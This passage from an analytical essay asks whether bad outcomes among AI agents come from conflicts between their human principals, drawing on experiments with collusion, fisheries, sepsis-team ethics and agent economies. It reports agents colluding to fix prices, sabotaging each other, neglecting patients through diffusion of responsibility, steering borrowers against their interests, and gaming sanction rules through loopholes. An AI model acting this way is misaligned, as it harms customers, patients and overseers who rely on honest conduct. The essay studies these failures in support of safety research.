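Even if conflict between people explains the bad results, settling their disputes need not be the way to prevent them. A thicker wall can end a quarrel about noise without either neighbour giving way, and people who have no quarrel may still need a new rule. The claim about remedies has the most practical consequences, because if settling disputes were the way to prevent bad results, diplomats, lawyers and regulators should do most of the work, and AI researchers could concentrate on making each agent faithful.

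### Why honest advisers might prevent a disaster

Carl Shulman made the best case for leaving the remedy to people and their faithful agents, in the discussion of Critch's Production Web. He assumed that governments would have AI advisers at least faithful enough not to lie about a coming catastrophe. These advisers would tell leaders that unregulated competition was about to kill them and everyone else. The leaders would then have a strong motive to stop it, much as they have had to avoid nuclear war.

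They would also have the means. Shulman put the combined economies of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at over $40 trillion and China's at over $14 trillion, out of a world economy of over $130 trillion. (The world figure seems to be adjusted for local prices, while the others don't, so he probably understated their share.) AI and computing are even more concentrated in these countries. These powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than survival. There are few enough of them to bargain with each other, and they are rich enough to give up a lot for safety and still stay ahead of everyone else.

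Shulman concluded that making each AI reasonably faithful would remove most of the risk in stories like Critch's, but he allowed for exceptions. AI might let small firms or countries match the superpowers before anyone could stop them. The United States and China might also knowingly take enormous risks despite good advice, though he thought they probably wouldn't. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10% chance of a race this century in which two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology until humanity dies out.

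I find Shulman's argument persuasive for disasters that a few powerful people can see coming and would not survive. It is much weaker for smaller losses, which most of the evidence about groups of agents concerns. An honest adviser could explain the race for speed among trading firms to a finance minister, but the minister might reasonably put more urgent problems first, because the race costs investors only a tiny fraction of each trade.

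### A war that neither side wanted

Jesse Clifton, who studies conflict between AI systems and is one of Hammond's co-authors, answered Shulman with a story about a war. Leaders on both sides hand most military decisions to AI systems that they wrongly believe to be extremely competent. The systems are mostly faithful, but they overestimate their own skill at bargaining. They commit themselves to retaliate automatically under certain conditions, tell their leaders, and persuade them in good faith that this is the safest strategy. Something then triggers the commitments, and the war moves too fast for the leaders to stop it, or the leaders decide that their systems can still fight it better than they can. At every step, the leaders and the systems think they are doing what is best for their own side.

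Shulman doubted that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to systems that were so bad at this. He expected that any AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons without human direction would forecast the danger reasonably well. Bargaining could still fail, but the AI should have told its leaders how likely failure was.

Clifton replied that leaders could misjudge their systems. After seeing AI outperform people in many fields, they might assume it does so in this one too, and competition could discourage them from checking. He also pointed out that governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before.

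People have also trusted machines when they shouldn't have. Hammond and colleagues describe a US missile defence system that shot down a British plane during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted it instead. The system couldn't explain how uncertain its output was, as a language model could, so the incident is better evidence of people deferring to a machine in a crisis than of how a capable adviser would behave.

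Both sides of this exchange could accept that the war is in one sense a conflict between principals, since the two countries want different things. They disagree about whether faithful agents would let that difference lead to a war that both countries would have given something up to avoid.

### Why capable agents can fail to make a deal

Economists and political scientists have studied the same puzzle in human wars. If fighting destroys things that both sides value, they should be able to find a settlement that both prefer. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, argues that three problems account for almost every case in which rational agents fail to do so. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

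One problem is private information. Suppose Ben would sell his bicycle for as little as $40. Ana's agent knows what the bicycle is worth to her, but Ben's agent knows only that there is a 60% chance it is worth $80 to her and a 40% chance it is worth $50. If Ben's agent makes a single final offer, a price of $79 gives Ben $39 more than his minimum six times in ten, or $23.40 on average. A price of $49 always leads to a sale but gives him only $9 more. So the agent asks for $79, and if the bicycle is worth $50 to Ana, they don't trade, although a price of $45 would have benefited them both.

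Ana's agent can't solve this by announcing that she would pay only $50, because it would have a reason to announce the same thing if she would pay $80. Cleverer agents might not help, since Ana's might get better at hiding her limit as Ben's gets better at inferring it. The agents need a way to prove such claims, and even then Ana may not want to reveal everything. Clifton suggests that AI agents could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and pass back only the information needed to reach a deal.

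Agents may also be unable to commit themselves. Two countries that both claim a holy site they can't divide could draw lots for it, but the loser has no reason to accept the result unless something binds it to. A country that expects its neighbour to become much stronger may attack now because the neighbour can't credibly promise to hold back later.

The remaining problem is miscoordination. Suppose two companies' agents have to divide $100 of joint profit. Each makes a binding demand without seeing the other's, and if the demands add up to more than $100, neither company gets anything. If each agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will demand $40 and a 10% chance that it will demand $60, it does best by demanding $60, for an expected $54. Both then demand $60, and the companies get nothing. Being better at keeping promises wouldn't help, because the deal fails when both agents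 are bound to their demands.

### Which conflicts would the principals endorse?

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) distinguishes conflicts that principals would endorse from those they wouldn't. A conflict is unendorsed if the principal, after thinking it over, would not have endorsed it when deploying the agent. The timing matters because a leader might approve of retaliation once a war has started and still wish the agent had never made the threat that led to it.

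The most plausible version of the reduction claim is that faithful agents fight only when their principals would endorse it. If so, the way to reduce conflict is to change what the principals want. Faithful agents can start a conflict that their principals would not endorse only if two things go wrong. First, an agent must lack an ability it needs to cooperate or misunderstand what its principal wants from the other side. Second, consulting the principal must fail to prevent the conflict.

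The distinction doesn't fully separate good outcomes from bad ones, because principals can endorse a strategy that sometimes leaves everyone worse off. Ben would probably endorse the $79 price, since it was the better bet, even though he and Ana both ended up without a deal that would have suited them.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues separate miscoordination, which occurs among agents with the same goal, from conflict and collusion, partly because they expect improvements in agents' capabilities to affect these problems differently. Agents with the same goal should get better at achieving it as they become better at communicating and predicting each other, but agents whose goals are at odds with the result we want may produce worse results as they become more capable.

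Agents can want the same kind of thing without having the same goals. Two runners who both want the gold medal have opposed goals, because only one can win it, while teammates who care only about whether their team wins have identical goals. When agents with identical goals can talk, one can announce a plan and the rest have no reason to depart from it.

Agents can't always talk to each other. Hammond and colleagues tested such a case with models that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. They trained one version of GPT-3.5 on the US custom of pulling over to the right, and another on an Indian custom of pulling over to the left. Although all the drivers wanted the ambulance to get through, the two versions together failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the original model. The models were old and the researchers gave them incompatible habits on purpose,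 so the experiment shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is.

This scheme defines "conflict" unusually broadly, as any result among agents with partly different goals that could have been better for some without being worse for others. Both war and overfishing count. In an experiment by Piatti and colleagues that Hammond and colleagues discuss, groups of language-model agents shared fish stocks, pastures and the right to pollute, and even the best models avoided collapse in only 54% of cases. These collapses didn't require any agent to want the others to do badly. Defenders of the reduction claim therefore can't infer from a failure in this category that someone wanted it.

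Collusion is different again because the agents cooperate successfully. *Institutional AI* attributes collusion to agents successfully pursuing the goals they were given, not to a flaw in any of them.

### Two tests

These categories describe how agents fail, but they don't settle how much of the failure comes from the people behind them. I suggest two tests of my own for that:

- **The common-aim test:** would the bad result persist if all the principals wanted the same outcome? If it would, their conflict can't be what produces it.
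- **The bargaining test:** would the principals have avoided the result if they could bargain freely, with full information and binding agreements? If they would, their aims may clash, but the loss comes from whatever prevented the bargain.

"The same outcome" has the same strict meaning here as it does for the team players. Drivers want the same outcome in this sense if they all want the lowest average travel time, but not if each wants a short trip for themselves.

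Researchers also need to decide what the principals want before looking at the result. Großmann warns that if they work out people's intentions afterwards, they can describe almost any harm as unintended, and misalignment becomes an explanation for everything. The claim that these results reduce to conflict among the principals has the same weakness, because a determined defender could always find a wish that one principal must have had and another must have opposed.

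| Result | Persists with a common aim? | Avoided by free bargaining? | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming game: M always beats Q | Yes | Yes, if anyone minded | All the agents wanted only to match, and M still won. Principals who disliked M could agree on Q and tell their agents. |
| Braess's roads: the shortcut slows everyone | No | Yes | Drivers who cared about the average trip would leave the shortcut. Selfish drivers would all sign a deal to close it. |
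| Seller collusion | No | Only in part | Sellers gain what buyers lose. A bargain could restore lost sales, but sellers would want payment for lower prices. |
| Race for trading speed | No | Yes, if everyone affected took part | Firms that cared about their combined profit wouldn't buy speed. A bargain could compensate the usual winners for stopping. |
| Team ethics gap | Yes | No bargain needed | There was only one client, so no dispute between clients could separate the team from the single agent. |
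| Three agents told to use different languages | Almost certainly not | Very probably | The fight began with incompatible instructions, but the users could have chosen one language or used separate servers. |

The naming game and the team ethics gap don't depend on conflict between principals. For the roads, the speed race and the three programming agents, the loss requires a clash of interests, but the clash doesn't fully explain it, because the people involved could have done better with the same interests. Only collusion looks mainly like a conflict between principals, and even there the principals on one side may not be in conflict with each other. If the buyers have no agents, the conflict isn't strictly among principals, so a defender of the reduction claim would have to widen it to include conflict with anyone the agents affect.

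Bargaining would only partly fix collusion, because it would remove the waste but not the transfer of money from customers to shops. Suppose shoes cost shops $60 a pair and the shops collude to charge $80. Ten customers buy a pair, so the shops make a $200 profit. Another ten would pay at most $70, so they go without. Free bargaining would let those ten buy shoes too, which adds $100 of benefit for the shops and customers to share. But the shops won't give up their $200 for nothing, so the first ten customers still have to pay it in one form or another.

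A single principal can have conflicting aims, which complicates the team ethics gap. In the sepsis task, the client wanted to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient. With 28 cases among 100 patients, the first target means treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if everyone else goes home at $500 each, the average is $1,445, which is over the limit. A team that misses more cases than a single agent may have chosen a different compromise without disobeying the client. But the team and the single agent served the same client with the same two aims, so those aims can't explain why they chose differently.

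Conflict among the principals also explains only part of the result in the experiment with three programming agents, which Anthropic based on behaviour it had observed in real use. The users' disagreement about a programming language explains why the agents got in each other's way, but not why they sabotaged each other.

### Will abler agents solve the rest?

A defender of the reduction claim can reply that the results which survive the common-aim test are just due to the agents' incompetence. Agents that understood each other and the whole task wouldn't drift into a bad convention or forget what the client wanted. On this view, these failures should disappear as agents improve, and only disputes between people will remain.

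Some evidence supports this. When Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game, agents running the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code but merged few of them, often because the changes clashed. Newer models merged most of theirs. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so mainly by avoiding each other's files, but Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still merged most of its changes.

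The team ethics gap is less encouraging. In *Aligning AI Teams*, software teams on the sepsis task caught a smaller share of cases than single agents did, and the most capable model did worst in this comparison:

| Model | Team's share of cases caught, compared with a single agent |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 5 percentage points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 point lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower |
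| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 59 points lower |

The study found no clear trend with capability, although Shen and colleagues had found that Opus 4.5 almost closed the gap on their version of this task. Results vary a lot between tasks, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on another task in the same study.

The paper's explanation also makes "incompetence" a doubtful description. Agents in teams tended to keep to their assigned parts even when they noticed a harm they would have fixed if working alone. The paper calls this diffusion of responsibility and compares it to bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. Keeping to an assigned task can be sensible, since an agent that rewrote its colleagues' work whenever it disagreed would cause other problems. So the agents may have followed their instructions well and still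 left nobody responsible for the patients.

More capable agents might also design better ways of cooperating. One participant in the discussion of Critch's story suggested that people could delegate this research to the first faithful AI systems, which would have a reason to make themselves more cooperative if they thought others might do the same. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that delegating the problem isn't safe and that developers are better placed to solve it than later systems. One reason waiting could be dangerous, according to Clifton, is that AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can build the more transparent successors that would help prevent them, and in a close race, stopping to build such successors could mean falling behind.

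Even very capable agents would find it hard to reach a bargain. Four thousand route-planning agents can exchange messages easily, but someone has to get the drivers to agree. Suppose the proposal is to leave the shortcut open and have every driver promise not to use it. A driver who refuses to sign gets a trip of about 40 minutes while everyone else takes 65, so a faithful agent that considers only its own driver's interests should advise its driver to let the others sign. A more skilful agent would recognize this advantage at least as clearly as a less skilful one. The drivers could make the deal take effect only if everyone signs, but if each signs with 99.9% probability, independently of the others, the chance that all 4,000 sign is less than 2%.

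More capable agents also don't give a say to people who were never part of the bargain. If sellers' agents get better at keeping prices high, customers without agents lose more. The bank's AI consultants wanted to steer borrowers into repeated refinancing. Those borrowers weren't the consultancy's clients either, and a more capable team could serve the bank better at their expense. These are conflicts between people, as the reduction claim predicts. But the people affected can't settle them through agents if they have none, and other people's agents have no reason to raise the matter unless their own principals care.

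## Can changing the rules of interaction change the result?

Sellers' agents may have no reason to care about customers, but a market operator can give them one by fining firms that collude. If a bad result comes from how agents interact, changing the rules in this way should improve it even when the models and their goals stay the same. Closing the shortcut would shorten trips for Braess's drivers, and batch auctions might curb the race for speed. Researchers have now tried similar changes with language models.

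### Fines and a written ban

The experiment in *Institutional AI* used pairs of agents, each running a firm that made two products. In every round, the agents chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. Each agent had to maximise its own firm's long-run profit, and the two couldn't talk to each other.

Firms can collude in such a market by dividing it between them. Suppose each product sells for $100 minus the number of units on sale. Firm 1 can make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and firm 2's costs are reversed. In equilibrium, each firm makes about 23 units of its cheaper product and 13 of the other. Both products sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $722 a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product and stops at 30 units, both prices rise to $70 and each firm earns $900 a round.

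The researchers ran 90 simulations in each of three conditions. In one, the agents had no rules. In another, their prompts included a ban on coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production, and a warning that someone might be monitoring them. In the third, a program checked the public market data for signs of collusion and punished offenders, with penalties that could rise from a warning to fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and then to suspension from the market. Firms could reduce their penalties by behaving well for two rounds.

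| | No rules | Written ban | Sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in matching and mixed pairs. Sanctions lowered the average score in all six combinations. The written ban had less consistent effects. It lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok agents but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents.

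In theory, sanctions deter collusion if

$$p\,S \ge \Delta\pi$$

where p is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, S is the cost of the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example above, colluding earns each firm an extra $178 a round. If the program catches it half the time, the penalty has to cost at least $356. A fine of 35% of $900 is only $315, but the next fine, at 75%, is $675.

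The threat of punishment alone didn't stop most agents from breaking the rules. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines, so the agents probably learned more from being punished than from reading about punishment.

The comparison with the written ban isn't entirely fair. Agents in the sanctions condition also got a notice every round that described their own and their rival's standing and advised them to diversify. The researchers had tuned the sanctions in trial runs but used a single fixed text for the ban. A condition with the notices but no fines would show how much the fines themselves mattered.

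A lower score also doesn't prove that customers paid less. The score measures how much each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product, not prices. Suppose firm 1 makes 18 units of A and 12 of B, and firm 2 does the reverse. Both products sell for $70 and each firm earns $780, which is more than the $722 it would earn in equilibrium. But they would score 0, because they are less specialised than they would be in equilibrium. Total profit did fall by 16% with sanctions, but some of that drop was presumably the fines themselves.

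### A fishery that recovered

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab kept the payoffs the same and changed how agents learned about each other's plans. In the game described in *Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026), six identical agents ran fishing companies that shared an ocean for 35 rounds, each trying to maximise its own catch. In the baseline version, agents told each other what they had decided and why.

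In the other version, each agent also described how its decision would change if conditions changed. For example, it might write that it could send out fewer boats if the others did the same. Software running alongside each agent combined the statements from that agent's neighbours and used them to adjust figures that fed into the agent's next decision. This system, the Ripple Effect Protocol, has no central controller.

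Both groups overfished at first, cutting the stock from about 2,500 fish to under 200. The baseline agents then held back at different times, so the stock stayed at 29. The agents with the protocol held back together and the stock rebounded to 701, then recovered again after they later overfished. The protocol group caught 30% more fish than the baseline group and earned $44,100, compared with $25,324.

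The profit figures are better evidence than the fish counts, since a stock that keeps rising and falling looks better or worse depending on when the game ends. Chopra, who helped design the protocol, doesn't report how many times the researchers ran this comparison. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test in which 12 agents fished for eight seasons. With the protocol, the stock stayed above a viable level for two seasons longer but still collapsed.

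The mechanism also favored conserving the fish. In the 2025 paper, the protocol adjusts "sustainable quotas" in the fishing game. The agents may have been as greedy as before, but the designers had built this goal into the software that advised them. The recovery therefore supports the idea that structure can change a result, but the designers partly determined the direction of the change.

The protocol also depends on honesty. A company could promise restraint, wait for the others to hold back, and then send out all its boats. Chopra and colleagues assumed cooperative agents and left false statements to later work. A faithful agent whose principal cares only about profit might have a good reason to make them.

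Honesty is less of a problem when everyone wants the same thing. The researchers also tested a supply chain in which all the agents wanted low costs, but each saw only its own stock and its neighbour's orders. When customer demand doubled, agents in the baseline version kept ordering too much and then too little. Their interests were aligned, so this waste didn't come from conflict. The protocol cut the chain's total cost from $7,300 to $4,251.

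### Advisers whose biases cancel out

Competition can sometimes help a person even if none of the competing agents is faithful to her. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults several AI models, each built by a drug company. Each model's objective includes patients' health but also favours its own company's drugs. If all the relevant companies take part, these biases can cancel out, so that the average of the models' objectives matches the doctor's.

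The general condition is that some weighted mix of the advisers' interests comes close to the user's:

$$\left|\left(\sum_i w_i U_i + c\right) - u\right| \le \varepsilon$$

Here u is the user's payoff on a scale from 0 to 1, U_i is adviser i's payoff, and c is a constant. The weights w_i are non-negative and add up to 1. The inequality must hold for every action the user might take and every state of the world. Collina and colleagues proved that if the user picks the one adviser whose behaviour serves her best, then in any equilibrium her payoff is at most 2ε lower than with a perfectly aligned adviser. If ε is 0.05, that is a difference of at most 0.1. She doesn't need to know the weights. The guarantee also holds if she consults all the advisers, provided that a perfectly aligned one could have led her to her best choice.

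In their two-adviser example, a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, who both know whether the defendant is guilty. The table gives everyone's payoff from each verdict.

| | Judge | Prosecutor | Defence lawyer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convict a guilty defendant | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Acquit a guilty defendant | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Convict an innocent defendant | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Acquit an innocent defendant | 2 | 0 | 2 |

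The judge's payoff is always the sum of the two advisers' payoffs. Halving it would give their average without changing what she wants, so her interests are exactly a mix of theirs. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, and each adviser commits in advance to a policy about what to reveal.

Suppose each adviser ignores the other. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge with no information convicts everyone. The defence lawyer vouches for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. Anyone the lawyer vouches for is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge acquits when the odds are even. She averages 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone without listening to either adviser. The prosecutor averages 2/3 and the defence lawyer 1.

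Now suppose the prosecutor notices what the defence lawyer is doing. By revealing the truth about every defendant, the prosecutor gets all the guilty ones convicted and averages 4/3 instead of 2/3. The judge then gets 2, the most she can. In general, because the advisers' payoffs add up to the judge's, whenever she could do better, at least one of them would gain by telling her everything. For the same reason, the advisers can't both gain by agreeing to hide the truth, the way sellers can by agreeing to fix prices.

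The condition fails when all the advisers share a bias. If every drug company's model prefers a prescription to exercise, no mix of their preferences matches those of a doctor who thinks some patients just need to walk more. Sellers all prefer higher prices, so the theorem does not apply to the customers of a cartel.

Collina and colleagues tested how closely a weighted mix can match a target. They had GPT-4.1-mini judge 1,000 moral scenarios, then repeated this with 100 rewordings of the prompt. The best mix of the reworded versions had about half the error of the best single version. This shows that combining imperfect copies can help, but not that a mix of real AI companies' interests would match those of their users. The theory also assumes that the user knows how each adviser behaves and draws the right conclusions from its advice.

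### Markets built for agents

Other proposals would redesign whole markets. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, discuss markets where agents trade mainly with each other. They call such a market a sandbox economy, and its permeability is how much it and the human economy can affect each other. They expect a highly permeable sandbox economy to develop by accident unless people plan something else.

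One suggestion is to give agents a separate currency and control how people exchange it for ordinary money. A crash among agents might then do less damage outside their market. The flash crash is a reason to want such a barrier, but it isn't evidence that this one would work. The barrier also can't be complete, because a market with no connection to human needs would be useless.

An agent currency could also settle small disputes. In one scenario from Tomašev and colleagues, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation, and the one that gives way is paid. Suppose Ana's and Ben's assistants did this with restaurants. If Ana's bids three credits and Ben's bids two, they book Ana's choice, Luigi's, and Ben's assistant gets the three credits to use another evening. Proposing a restaurant three weeks early would no longer give either assistant an advantage. But each would have some reason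 to understate how much its principal cares, and a new race could replace the race to propose first. Tomašev and colleagues think assistants may come to negotiate more and more often in search of better deals, much as trading firms came to trade faster.

They also recommend credentials that let agents prove things about themselves. These could support reputations, which seem to help: Claude agents in the donor game cooperated more when they could see further into each other's past. But a reputation does little to deter cheating if an agent can easily start again under a new name. If a bad record costs a seller $10 on each of its next 20 deals, cheating a customer out of $50 leaves the seller $150 worse off. If the seller can escape that record by buying a new identity for $5, it ends up $45 ahead. Identities can also be stolen. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, mentions a data breach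 at Moltbook that exposed 1.5 million of the agents' access tokens.

Ruan also checked the network around OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, against a list of 64 functions that a stable society supposedly needs, and found public evidence for at most 19% of them. The list comes from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of human societies, so the figure means little unless agents need the same institutions. It does suggest that builders have focused on technical tools and done little about governance.

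Whether anyone can impose such rules depends on who controls the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department published in August, distinguish three settings:

- **Singular governance:** one organisation runs all the agents and can change any of them. The consultancy teams that gave less ethical advice than single agents would belong here.
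- **Federated governance:** several organisations accept common rules, as in a marketplace. An operator could fine colluding sellers here, but no single seller could.
- **Open environments:** agents meet on the public internet with no central authority, so useful controls depend on public infrastructure and collective action.

The report's main practical suggestion is that an organisation should work out which setting it is in before deploying agents, and recognise which risks it can't control alone. Reid and colleagues drew on existing research and conversations with practitioners. They don't recommend policies or directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents, such as Ana's and Ben's.

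### Who writes the rules?

People who design institutions have their own interests, as Douglass North warned. In the sanctions experiment, the rules were public and the program logged every penalty. Outsiders could therefore check whether an operator had followed its rules, but they couldn't tell from the log whether the rules were fair. For example, a platform that also sells its own products could set a market-share limit that only its rivals exceed.

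Agents can also exploit badly written rules. A warning in the sanctions experiment carried no penalty, so two firms could divide the market until they were warned, behave until the warning expired, and start again. The researchers list such "zero-cost cycles" among the loopholes that future tests should look for. Loopholes are a particular danger for their approach because the companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, proposes environments where complying is each agent's best choice, so that nobody has to rely on its values. An agent that complies only out of self-interest will look for the way to comply that demands the least of it. Ruan similarly concedes that deceptive agents will treat institutions as constraints to get around.

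The strongest objection in favour of the reduction claim is that someone has to agree to the rules or impose them. Total profit rose by 74% under the fishing protocol, so all six companies could benefit by sharing the gain. Sanctions reduced the sellers' total profit, so sellers would be unlikely to support them, and customers or a government would have to impose them. Tomašev and colleagues point out that no single actor controls how permeable an agent economy is, so changing it is itself a collective action problem. In cases like these, redesigning the market shifts the conflict among principals from prices to rules.

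But winning that argument over rules isn't enough, because even principals who agree on what they want have to find rules that make their agents produce it. A government could persuade every seller to accept a ban on collusion, put the ban in every agent's prompt, and still get nearly as much collusion as before. In both versions of the game, the fishing companies would have earned more with a healthy fish stock, but only one group of agents let it recover.
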